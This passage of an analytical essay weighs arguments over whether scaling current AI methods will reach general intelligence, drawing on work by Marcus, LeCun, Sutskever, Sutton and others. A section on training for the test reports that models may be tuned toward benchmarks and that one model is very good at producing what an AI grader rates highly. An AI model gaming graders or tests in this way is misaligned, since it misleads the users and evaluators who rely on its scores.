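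On balance, the change counts in favour of existing methods, because it combined known techniques. But it also makes the claim harder to test, because the view can never be wrong if "existing methods" comes to include every addition that succeeds. Amodei's version of February 2026 is specific enough that it would be wrong if AGI turned out to require, for example, a new learning rule that lets a model keep changing its weights while in use without losing old skills.

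### Whether there is enough text

Even if scaling would be enough in principle, companies might not be able to scale far enough. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 5x a year, and at that rate a 100-fold increase takes about 2.9 years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grew about 4x a year over the last decade, and at that rate the same increase takes 3.3 years.

Text could run short on a similar timescale. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated by one of their methods that a model with one trillion parameters needs 26.5 trillion tokens to make the best use of its compute, and one with ten trillion needs 292 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, in *Will we run out of data?* (2024), estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be a third of that or three times as much. They expected models to use all of it at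 some point between 2026 and 2032.

Training the ten-trillion-parameter model would take about 35 times as much compute as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If training compute grows 5x a year, such a run would become possible in late 2027. That date assumes that companies put all the compute into pretraining and divide it between model size and text as Hoffmann and colleagues' method implies, with about 29 tokens per parameter at this size. In practice, reinforcement learning takes some of the compute, which delays the shortage. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that this division minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. A company with many users has a reason to train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

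If the supply of text stops growing, larger models still improve, but with diminishing returns, because the data term in the formula no longer shrinks. Companies can repeat text, as Hoffmann and colleagues did when they trained on Wikipedia more than three times over, although their formula assumes fresh data. Companies can also have models generate new data. Genewein and colleagues think that practice in simulations and in the real world may overcome a shortage relatively smoothly. Their view is most convincing for mathematics and code, where a program can discard wrong answers. For a subject like labour history, it is harder to see how to tell a good invented document from a plausible bad one.

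### The cost of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs less human text than pretraining, but it uses compute less efficiently. A model gets a correction at every token in pretraining, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write many thousands of tokens before it receives a single score. Longer tasks increase the compute needed for each score.

Early growth in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because it began as a small part of the total. Suppose it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises total compute by about 9%. A second tenfold increase makes it as large as pretraining and nearly doubles the total, and a third multiplies the total by 5.5. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain, the gains will then arrive more slowly unless the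 methods improve.

Returns to scaling showed some signs of weakening in 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) observed that large increases in reinforcement learning, and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, had not produced very large jumps in capability. It also judged that pretraining was yielding smaller gains than before. But the post forecast roughly steady progress, and models have since improved on long tasks faster than it expected. Amodei said in February 2026 that pretraining was still producing gains.

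### Money and power

Genewein and colleagues divide the growth in compute into two parts. The amount of compute that a dollar buys rises about 1.5x a year, and investment in hardware rises about 2.5x a year. At those rates, a 100-fold increase in compute would raise the cost of a $1 billion training run to about $25 billion, and another 100-fold increase would raise it to about $600 billion. Only a few companies could pay for the first increase, and the second would need revenue on a scale that no company has ever had.

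This limit already leads Amodei to buy less compute than his technical forecast would justify. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from roughly $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, but companies have to order data centres a year or two in advance. He told Patel that Anthropic would go bankrupt if he committed to $1 trillion a year of compute for the end of 2027 and revenue came to $800 billion. Even a company that fully believes in scaling may therefore have to stop if customers are slow to pay for the results. Fortune (2026) contrasted Amodei's caution with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that the largest technology companies were committing.

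Electricity is another limit. If chips did 40% more calculations per unit of energy each year, a 100-fold increase in compute over 2.9 years would still need about 38 times the power for a training run of the same length. A run that now uses one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need 38 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity demand of the United Kingdom. Companies can spread a run over several sites or let it take longer, but they cannot build power stations as quickly as they have been buying chips.

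Better algorithms ease all of these limits somewhat. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year, mostly through many small improvements. Multiplied by the growth in hardware and investment, this gives growth of about 10x a year in "effective compute", the amount the older algorithms would have needed for the same results. Even if spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still provide about 4.5x a year. That may be too optimistic, because researchers find many of these improvements by running large experiments, which also need compute. The report considers it possible that growth continues until the end of the decade without major obstacles, but also that current methods reach their limits by then.

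### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

So far, AI models have improved steadily as scale has grown. The best evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI built it because no single test stays useful for long. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often become too easy within two years of release. A statistical model uses the pattern of scores across all the tests to estimate how difficult each test is and how capable each AI model is. Two AI models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that share tests with both.

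The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, so people who predicted that year that improvement was about to stop were wrong. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. A year of progress is about 70% of the difference between those two models.

The index's steady rise depends on inputs that have been growing exponentially. Training compute has grown 5x a year while the index has risen 14 points a year, which is about 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute growth fell to 2x a year and every other source of progress slowed in proportion, the index would rise by only 6 points a year. Better algorithms might prevent that slowdown, but the index does not measure their contribution separately from that of compute or of training aimed at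 the kinds of problems that appear in tests.

No score on the index corresponds to AGI, either. A higher score means doing better on existing tests, most of which have clear questions and answers that are easy to check. The index could keep rising by 14 points a year without models gaining an ability that few of these tests require, such as getting steadily better at one particular job over several months.

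## The view that today's models lack necessary components

Some researchers accept that scaling keeps raising test scores but think that today's models lack parts that general intelligence requires, and that training on more text will not produce them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the missing part is a system of explicit symbols and rules. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks it is an internal model that predicts the results of the system's actions. Iris van Rooij and colleagues go further and say they have proved that no practical method can learn human-like intelligence from data.

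### Marcus's ten limits

*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) lists ten limits of the method. Marcus wrote that it needs huge amounts of data, transfers little of what it learns to new situations, has no natural way to represent a clause inside another clause, and struggles to infer what a text leaves unstated. He also wrote that its workings are opaque, that it makes little use of existing knowledge, and that it inherently cannot tell causes from correlations. The remaining limits he listed are that it assumes a stable world, gives answers that nobody can fully trust, and is hard to build dependable products with.

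Marcus traced many of these limits to one problem, which he had first demonstrated in 1997. He trained small neural networks to return whatever number they received. The inputs and outputs were in binary, with one unit for each digit, and all the training examples were even numbers. The networks returned those correctly, along with some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network returned 14. Odd numbers end in 1 in binary, and no training example did, so the networks never learned to switch on the last output unit. A person would guess the rule "return x", where x is a variable that can stand for any number, and would correctly return 15.

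He argued that the much larger networks of 2017 had the same weakness. A program that played the Atari game Breakout very well failed when researchers moved its paddle to a slightly different height. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen models that answered questions about short passages. Adding an irrelevant sentence to each passage cut average accuracy from 75% to 36%.

### What has changed since 2018

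Language models have overcome several of these limits. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an idea from a verbal definition. He invented the word "schmister" for a sister aged between 10 and 21, and pointed out that a person who hears the definition can immediately work out who has one. Current models can do this too, if the definition is in their context window. Ordinary chatbots also now easily answer questions that Marcus thought "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for", such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

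Models have also become much better at drawing conclusions that aren't stated in any text. In March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is well beyond what Marcus's 2018 description would suggest, although a single success doesn't establish that a model reasons reliably.

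He had qualified most of the limits he described with "thus far", so progress alone does not refute him, but it does count against his diagnosis. He said the failure to generalize beyond the training examples was the main reason to look for a different kind of solution, yet these improvements came mostly from training larger networks on far more varied text. His defenders can reply that the text is now so varied that few questions fall outside it. The weakness would then appear less often but still exist. Similarly, the 1997 network would have handled 15 if its training had included odd numbers.

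Nobody can read a model's reasons off its billions of weights. Models also still need far more data than people do, and they still make surprising mistakes. In a talk at the Royal Society in London on 2 October 2025, Marcus mentioned systems that could not label the parts of an elephant or that drew five hands when asked for three, according to R&D World. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, adds his story of a self-driving car that hit a jet at an airport because it had not been trained to avoid jets. These examples are anecdotal, and developers may have since fixed some of the faults, but the examples fit the "jagged" abilities that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

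### The Royal Society keynote

In *The Grand AGI Delusion*, a post about his talk of the same name, Marcus summed up the talk's message as "We aren't close to AGI". He told the audience that society was making a trillion-dollar bet that AGI is close. He said scaling laws are observations, like Moore's Law, and can stop holding in the same way. He cited Meta's Llama 4, which he said "fell off the curve", and GPT-5, which he called "just okay", as signs that this was happening.

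Marcus was right that nothing guarantees scaling laws will continue to hold. But two disappointing releases were weak evidence that progress was ending, and the best score on Epoch AI's index has kept rising at about the same rate. His case against relying on pretraining alone is stronger, since much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning and using more compute for each answer.

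He also argued that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, whereas language models rely on one mechanism, attention, to predict sequences. This is a reasonable description of the mind, but a uniform design can still develop specialised parts, as image networks do with their edge and face detectors. Marcus prefers specialised systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, and he suggested that AGI "might not even be the right goal, at least right now". This advice about what to build has little bearing on how soon AGI could arrive.

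### Combining networks with symbols

Marcus wants to keep neural networks but combine them with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write down facts and rules explicitly. This combination is called neurosymbolic AI. The equation F = ma is symbolic in this sense, because it gives the right force for any mass and acceleration, including untried values. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) calls the strengths of the two approaches complementary, since networks learn well but generalize poorly, and symbolic systems do the reverse.

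A hybrid architecture that combines neural networks with symbol manipulation is only the first of four steps in the plan Marcus (2020) sets out in *The Next Decade in AI*. The others are a large store of knowledge, some of it abstract and causal; the ability to reason with that knowledge; and "cognitive models", meaning internal models of the situation the system is dealing with.

Symbolic programs can greatly reduce the amount of data an AI system needs. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a system that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network recognizes the objects, and a symbolic program works through the question. In *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a *Nature* article reprinted in Scientific American, Mao says that a network alone needs 700,000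 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needs a tenth of that. With 7,000 examples, her system still reaches 92%. The program already contains the logic for combining "rubber", "behind" and "green", so the system doesn't have to learn it from pictures.

Everyday knowledge is much harder to put into rules than a table of coloured blocks. Researchers have been trying to do it since 1984 in a project called Cyc, which now holds more than 25 million statements, such as "people love their children". But some people don't, and much of common sense has similar exceptions. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who supervised Mao and is happy to use symbols where they help, said that trying to turn common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

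Strict rules are also technically difficult to combine with neural networks, which learn through small changes to their weights. A strict rule either applies or does not, so a small change usually has no effect on the result and gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Some designs get round this by softening the rules. Logic tensor networks, for example, let a statement be partly true, with any value between 0 and 1.

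Sutton agrees with Marcus that language models are not the answer, and he saluted Marcus for criticizing them before others did. Marcus presents him as a convert, but Sutton rejects the remedy Marcus proposes. He told *Nature* that the bitter lesson still applies and that adding a hand-built symbolic element "is probably a mistake".

### Whether coding agents vindicate Marcus

Marcus thinks AI companies have quietly adopted his approach. TechTalks' *Why harness engineering is becoming the new AI moat* (2026) recounts how a packaging error in March 2026 exposed about 512,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Most of what leaked was the harness, the ordinary software around a language model that gives it files, runs the commands it writes and manages its memory. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a file of 3,167 lines with 486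 branch points, much of it if-then rules. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is "neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

If the rules inside Claude Code were responsible for its success, the same model should do worse without them. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, tested roughly this. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. It also ran both models in its own general-purpose harnesses, one of which just lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither commercial product appeared to do better than METR's harnesses.

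Results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, also suggest that a strong model needs little additional software. One SWE-bench comparison gives every model only a command line and a simple loop. With that setup, Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of the problems, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The score may be inflated because OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of these problems in training.

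Harnesses sometimes affect performance. On tests of reproducing published research, Opus 4.5 did dramatically better in Claude Code than in an older harness. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues find tentative evidence that harnesses designed for a particular test can beat a general-purpose one in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Good conventional software around a model is therefore worth having, but these results fall far short of showing that symbols, rather than better models, explain the progress.

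One of Marcus's own experiments suggests the opposite. In 2023 he and Doug Lenat, the founder of Cyc, reported asking GPT-3 to translate a sentence about someone touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's logical language. The output looked right at first, but one of its statements meant that the date was touching the object. A symbolic system was available, but GPT-3 was not good enough to use it. Today's models routinely write working code, a skill they acquired through training.

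Marcus has somewhat better evidence from mathematics. *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) draws on two DeepMind systems that had just done well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In AlphaProof, a neural network proposes the steps of a proof in a formal language called Lean, and a conventional program checks every step. The checker rejects invalid arguments however plausible they look, a guarantee that neural networks lack. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42. A year later, however, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 on the new problems, writing their proofs in ordinary language with no formal checker. Proof checkers are very useful, especially for scoring attempts during reinforcement learning, but a model can evidently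 reach that level in the contest without one.

Marcus counts any system that calls a piece of code as neurosymbolic, and *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) describes the field as a "broad church". On that definition he is right that the best systems are neurosymbolic, but so is nearly every AI product, and the claim no longer conflicts with the case for scaling. Believers in scaling weaken their own claim in the same way when they count every successful addition as an "existing method". Marcus's original claim was more interesting: networks need explicit variables and rules to generalize well, and they do not acquire these by learning to use a calculator.

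### LeCun's proposed architecture

LeCun agrees with Marcus that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI, but he wants to replace their learning method with another that is still entirely neural. He set out a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Its central component is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions.

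The system would use this model to plan. It first forms an internal description of the current situation. It then predicts where a sequence of actions would lead and scores the predicted outcome. After adjusting the actions to improve the score, it carries out the first one, observes the result and repeats the process. A language model has no separate stage of this kind. It can write out a plan, but it does so one token at a time, and LeCun argues that errors build up as the text gets longer.

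To learn the world model, LeCun proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, such as a picture or a word. When JEPA learns from video, training works like this:

1. Take two related pieces of the video, x and y. For example, x could be a few seconds of film and y the few seconds that follow.
2. An encoder network turns x into an embedding, s_x. Another encoder turns y into an embedding, s_y.
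3. A predictor network receives s_x and tries to predict s_y. It can also receive an extra input, z, for information that x does not contain, such as an action or an unknown choice.
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the predicted embedding and the real s_y.

If the encoders turned every video into the same list of numbers, every prediction would be perfect, but the system would have learned nothing. Training has to prevent this "collapse". One method LeCun described requires each number in the embedding to vary from one video to another, and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. The system must also limit how much information z can hold, because otherwise z could contain the answer.

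LeCun's example is a car approaching a fork in the road. The embeddings could record the car's position, direction and speed, and z could record whether it goes left or right. The encoders can leave out the trees beside the road. A model that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every leaf, which is impossible and doesn't help predict where the car will go. If the car could turn either way but the model can give only one prediction, it tends to produce a blurred average of both.

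Words are easier to predict than pixels. A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens and can give each one a probability, so it can express uncertainty without blurring the possible outcomes together. This doesn't work for video, because nobody can list every possible next frame. LeCun's main objection to text is that it leaves out most of what people and animals learn by watching and acting. For example, people rarely write down what happens to a glass when someone pulls the tablecloth under it, because they assume everybody knows.

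### V-JEPA 2 and AMI Labs

Meta tested the idea on robots in 2025 with a system called V-JEPA 2. Researchers trained its encoder and predictor on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained another predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm and its movements. They installed the system on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. They gave the system a picture of the goal, and it searched for movements that it predicted would lead to an embedding closest to the picture's.

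On average, robots using V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, an earlier system trained to imitate recorded robot movements, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. V-JEPA 2 had not seen these objects before, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

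These are good results for so little robot data, and they support LeCun's claim that predictions in an abstract space can guide action. But the tasks were short, and the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the final one. Each movement took about 16 seconds to plan. The experiment did not involve the kind of planning LeCun most wants, in which a system breaks a distant goal into smaller goals by itself.

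LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop the approach further. According to Transformer, a news site about AI, the company aims to build world models that could simulate cause and effect beyond the physical world, for example to plan a product launch in a new market. V-JEPA 2 is Meta's work, and moving a cup across a table is little evidence of whether AMI Labs can reach that aim.

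### World models inside language models

LeCun's argument is weaker if language models already form world models without being designed to. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only to predict the next move in Othello games, using lists of moves without the board or the rules. Its predictions were almost always legal moves.

Li and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to classify each square as empty, black or white from the first network's internal activity. The probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when it was given the activity of an untrained network. To check whether the first network used this information, they altered its internal activity as if a disc had changed colour. Its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. The network had therefore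 built a model of the board and was using it, although it had been trained only to predict the next move.

Othello is a tiny world, but similar evidence exists for real language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2. But this is knowledge of a fixed map, and LeCun wants a model that also predicts the effects of actions. The Othello network is closer to that.

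Other experiments have found much less coherent world models. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks gave valid directions nearly all the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained streets that do not exist, including some that passed over other streets. Closing just 1% of the streets reduced one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%, because it often failed to give a valid route after a detour.

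Predicting a sequence can produce a world model, which undermines the claim that a network trained on text can have no model of the world at all. But accurate predictions do not guarantee a good model. LeCun still has a serious argument about efficiency and reliability, since a system trained to predict the results of actions may learn a more dependable model from less data. It is hard to tell from networks trained on Othello and taxi routes whether the models inside today's largest systems are good enough for general intelligence.

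### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

Marcus and LeCun both expect some kind of machine to become far more capable. The cognitive scientist Van Rooij and five colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that learning human-like intelligence from data is computationally intractable. If they are right, a new learning method would not help either, because their theorem covers every method of learning from examples.

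A problem is tractable in this sense if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, n. For a problem of size 100, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million, which a computer can finish in a fraction of a second. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to finish in practice.

The theorem concerns a learner that receives examples of situations and human-like behaviour in them. The learner must find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves suitably in new situations drawn from the same source. The standard is very low, since the program only has to beat random choice by a margin that is not vanishingly small. If one of two possible responses is suitable, random choice is right 50% of the time, and 51% would be enough.

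Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no tractable method can do this for every possible source of examples, assuming that no efficient randomised method can solve all the problems in a class called NP. Nearly all computer scientists accept that assumption. The proof starts from the known hard problem of distinguishing examples that some short program explains perfectly from examples that no short program can predict much better than chance. Anyone with a tractable learner could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. Whether that program beat chance would show which kind of examples they were. This would solve the hard problem efficiently, so no such learner can exist.

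The weak point is the phrase "every possible source". No practical amount of data would let a learner predict some sources, such as a short program that uses a secret key to produce answers that look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. But the claim about AI depends on human behaviour being that hard to learn, which the theorem does not establish. Michael Guerzhoy made this objection in *Barriers to complexity-theoretic proofs that achieving AGI using machine learning is intractable* (2024), pointing out that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the examples are distributed. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, when people ask for directions, the reply usually mentions streets.

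Guerzhoy saw two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to determine which sources of examples count. It would also have to account for the inductive biases of particular learning systems, meaning the kinds of pattern each system tends to find first. A system whose biases suit human language could learn it quickly and still fail on data generated using a secret key.

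Defenders of the theorem can fairly answer that nobody has proved human behaviour easy to learn, but that leaves open a question the paper claimed to have settled. Results of this kind have also been a poor guide to practice before. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved, under a similar assumption, that training a network of just three neurons is intractable in the worst case. Engineers can now routinely train networks with many billions of weights because the data they use are nothing like the worst case.

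## The view that today's models learn in the wrong way

Van Rooij and colleagues argued that no practical method can learn human-like intelligence from data. Sutskever takes the fact that people learn it as proof that a machine could too. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview of 25 November 2025, he told Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this their most fundamental problem. Unlike Marcus, he doesn't want to add symbols. He thinks networks learn badly, needing far more practice than people do and carrying less of it over to other tasks.

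### Training for the test

Sutskever tried to explain why models did so well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. He described a user asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first. Few programmers who could pass the same tests would alternate between two bugs in this way.

One of Sutskever's explanations, which he called whimsical, was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. He gave more weight to how companies choose training material. In pretraining they use all the text they can get, but in reinforcement learning somebody must decide which exercises to build. He suspected that people take inspiration from the tests they want the next model to look good on. Patel remarked that the researchers would then be the ones gaming the reward.

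Sutskever's explanation also depends on poor generalization. If skills carried over well, practice at contest problems would also improve ordinary programming, and training for the test would do little harm. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then on variations of them.

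The analogy explains well why a high score might mislead, but it fits models imperfectly. The first student gave up 10,000 hours she could have spent learning other things, whereas a company can train the same model on contests, law and bookkeeping. Patel also asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that some people have "it", which names the missing ability without explaining it.

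He based his suspicion about tests only on what he had heard about companies' practices, and offered no data. Some reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a year later fit his suspicion. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi judged in November 2026 that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more to do to make its new models nice to work with. But thezvi's review is one person's impression of one model, and it doesn't establish that training shaped by tests caused these problems.

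### Value functions

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model receives one score at the end, and that score applies to every step it took. Sutskever said that OpenAI apparently trained o1, its first reasoning model, this way. A value function is a part of the system that estimates partway through how well things are going. Similarly, a chess player who carelessly loses a piece knows at once that she has blundered, and can learn from it without finishing the game.

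Suppose a value function gives an attempted proof a 60% chance of success. The model follows one approach for a thousand steps, and the estimate falls to 20%. Training can use that 40-point drop to make the model less likely to choose the same approach next time, even if it never completes the proof. Sutton and Andrew Barto described an algorithm of this kind, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s, and according to Transformer, the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm.

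Sutskever thinks that people have an unusually robust value function and that emotions are part of it. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. A teenager learning to drive can feel when she is driving badly, even if no instructor scores each turn.

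Patel raised a difficulty from a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. A model can take so many paths through a problem that it may be hard to learn what a half-finished attempt is worth, especially in programming, where a wrong idea often comes before the right one. Sutskever replied that this was "nothing deep learning can't do". But he also conceded that anything a model can learn with a value function, it can learn without one, only more slowly. Value functions would therefore speed up training but might not fix poor generalization.

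When asked how to fix the problem, Sutskever said he had many opinions but could not discuss them freely, so the most important part of his case is secret. He also has a financial interest in it, because he runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company he founded to pursue those ideas.

### What changed between 2018 and 2025

Sutskever now divides the field's history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Scaling appealed to companies because it was a low-risk way to spend money, but he thinks it left the field with more companies than ideas. He accepted that models with 100 times the scale would be different but did not believe that everything would be transformed, a judgement he did not support with a calculation.

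Sutskever expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", although companies might still earn enormous revenue from them. Over the following year, the best result on Epoch AI's index of test scores kept rising at about its earlier rate, but Sutskever distrusts test scores and could reasonably discount this. A better check on his view would be whether models start to learn unfamiliar work from little experience.

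Sutskever's preferred alternative needs less compute at first. Like OpenAI's 2018 analysis, he cited the transformer, saying that no experiment in the original paper used more than 64 chips, which he put at about two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer won people over only as researchers tested it at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed, and also accepted that building the very best system takes a lot of compute.

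He still allows for the possibility he affirmed in his 2018 talk. When Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a person, he answered "5 to 20" years, which means between 2030 and 2045. At most the first half of that range counts as near-term. In 2018 growing compute was a main reason for his optimism, but by 2025 he no longer expected more of the existing recipe to be enough. He still expects neural networks to reach human-level learning. The change in his view is not a complete reversal, because he had already told Reese in 2019 that important pieces were missing.

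His target changed too. He said the term AGI arose as a reaction to "narrow AI" and suggests a finished system that can already do everything. People are not AGIs in that sense, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need as they go. He has in mind something more like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little but could be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. This target is much closer to Chollet's definition than to the one in OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI by what it can do.

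### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Sutton goes further than Sutskever and doubts that imitating text is the right place to start. He argued this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and again in an interview with Patel that September. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what a person would write, whereas Sutton wants an agent to predict the results of its actions, observe them, and correct itself.

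The difference matters to Sutton because an agent with a goal has a standard of right and wrong. If it wants a plant to grow and the plant dies, it did something wrong, regardless of what has been written about growing plants. A language model in pretraining is scored on how well it predicts the next word of a document, whether or not the document is true or useful. Sutton's agent would also have no separate training stage and would keep learning for as long as it operated, as animals do.

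Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, gives a more formal reason to think that acting matters. Suppose records show that people who take a certain vitamin are healthier. The vitamin may improve health, or people who look after themselves may be more likely to buy it. Both explanations can produce the same records, but they imply different results if a doctor gives the vitamin to someone who would not otherwise have taken it. Observations alone, however many there are, generally can't show which explanation is right, but a learner that can give out the vitamin at random can find out.

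The result is standard and correct, but it counts less against language models than Thomas suggests. Their training text includes reports of millions of experiments that people performed. During reinforcement learning, the models can also run programs and see what happens.

An agent that learns from experience alone can struggle to get started. If it types random characters, it will almost never produce a working program, so it will almost never receive a reward to learn from. Patel argued to Sutton that imitation supplies a useful starting point. Reasoning models seem to support his argument, since they begin with pretraining and then improve by trial and error. Go is a better example for Sutton, because DeepMind's programs eventually did best with no human games. But a Go program can play itself any number of times and always gets a clear result. Sutskever, who once had high hopes for self-play,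 told Patel that competition between agents mostly develops a narrow set of skills, such as negotiation and strategy.

Current models therefore do some of what Sutton asks. They learn from the results of their actions, but only on exercises that companies have prepared, and they normally stop learning when the product is released.

### How much data people need

Someone who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 7.3 million a year, or roughly 100 million by the age of 14. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, and leading developers now routinely use over 10 trillion. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 10 trillion tokens is about 7.5 trillion words, roughly 75,000 times what that person hears by 14.

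This is the usual evidence that models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need far more experience than people to reach a given level of skill. But the model also ends up knowing far more than any 14-year-old, so the two have not reached the same level. Sutskever acknowledged that a 15-year-old knows much less, but claimed that they know it more deeply and would not make some of the mistakes models make.

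A common reply is that words are a small part of what a child takes in. LeCun, who uses this point to argue for training on video, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, that comes to about 115 terabytes. By this count, the child has had nearly three times as much data as a model trained on ten trillion tokens, which take up 40 terabytes at four bytes each.

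But most of that visual data is repetition, such as the same kitchen from slightly different angles. Sutskever told Patel that by five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive, even though a five-year-old spends most of his time at his parents' house. People who are blind from birth are stronger evidence, because they learn to speak, reason and do mathematics without any of that visual data. Sensory data may explain much of a child's grasp of objects and space, but doesn't seem to explain why people learn abstract subjects from so few examples.

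Amodei also gives the other common reply, that evolution has already done much of a person's learning. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He argues that if people learn even these quickly and reliably, they probably have a better general way of learning than today's models do.

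That argument is plausible but not conclusive. Evolution could have prepared people for mathematics indirectly, through abilities such as planning a hunt or following a story. Still, the human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, so it cannot contain nearly as much knowledge as 40 terabytes of text. It has room for a good learning method and some useful biases. If evolution produced those, the evolutionary reply explains why people learn faster but does not show that networks already have an equally good method.

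Another possible obstacle, Sutskever said, is that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think. If so, a machine that learned as well as a person might need far more compute, even if somebody worked out the method.

Driving is a popular but less clear-cut example. Florida requires learners to log 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, according to Transformer. At 30 miles an hour, a learner would cover 1,500 miles in that time, so Waymo's cars have driven about 130,000 times as far on real roads. But the cars drove many of those miles after they had already learned to drive, and the learner had been using her eyes for about 16 years before her first lesson.

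The fairest comparison would give an adult and a fully trained model the same few examples of something new to both, as Chollet tried to do with his ARC puzzles. Models can learn a surprising amount from a few examples in the context window, but whether they can retain it is a separate question.

### Why new training erases old skills

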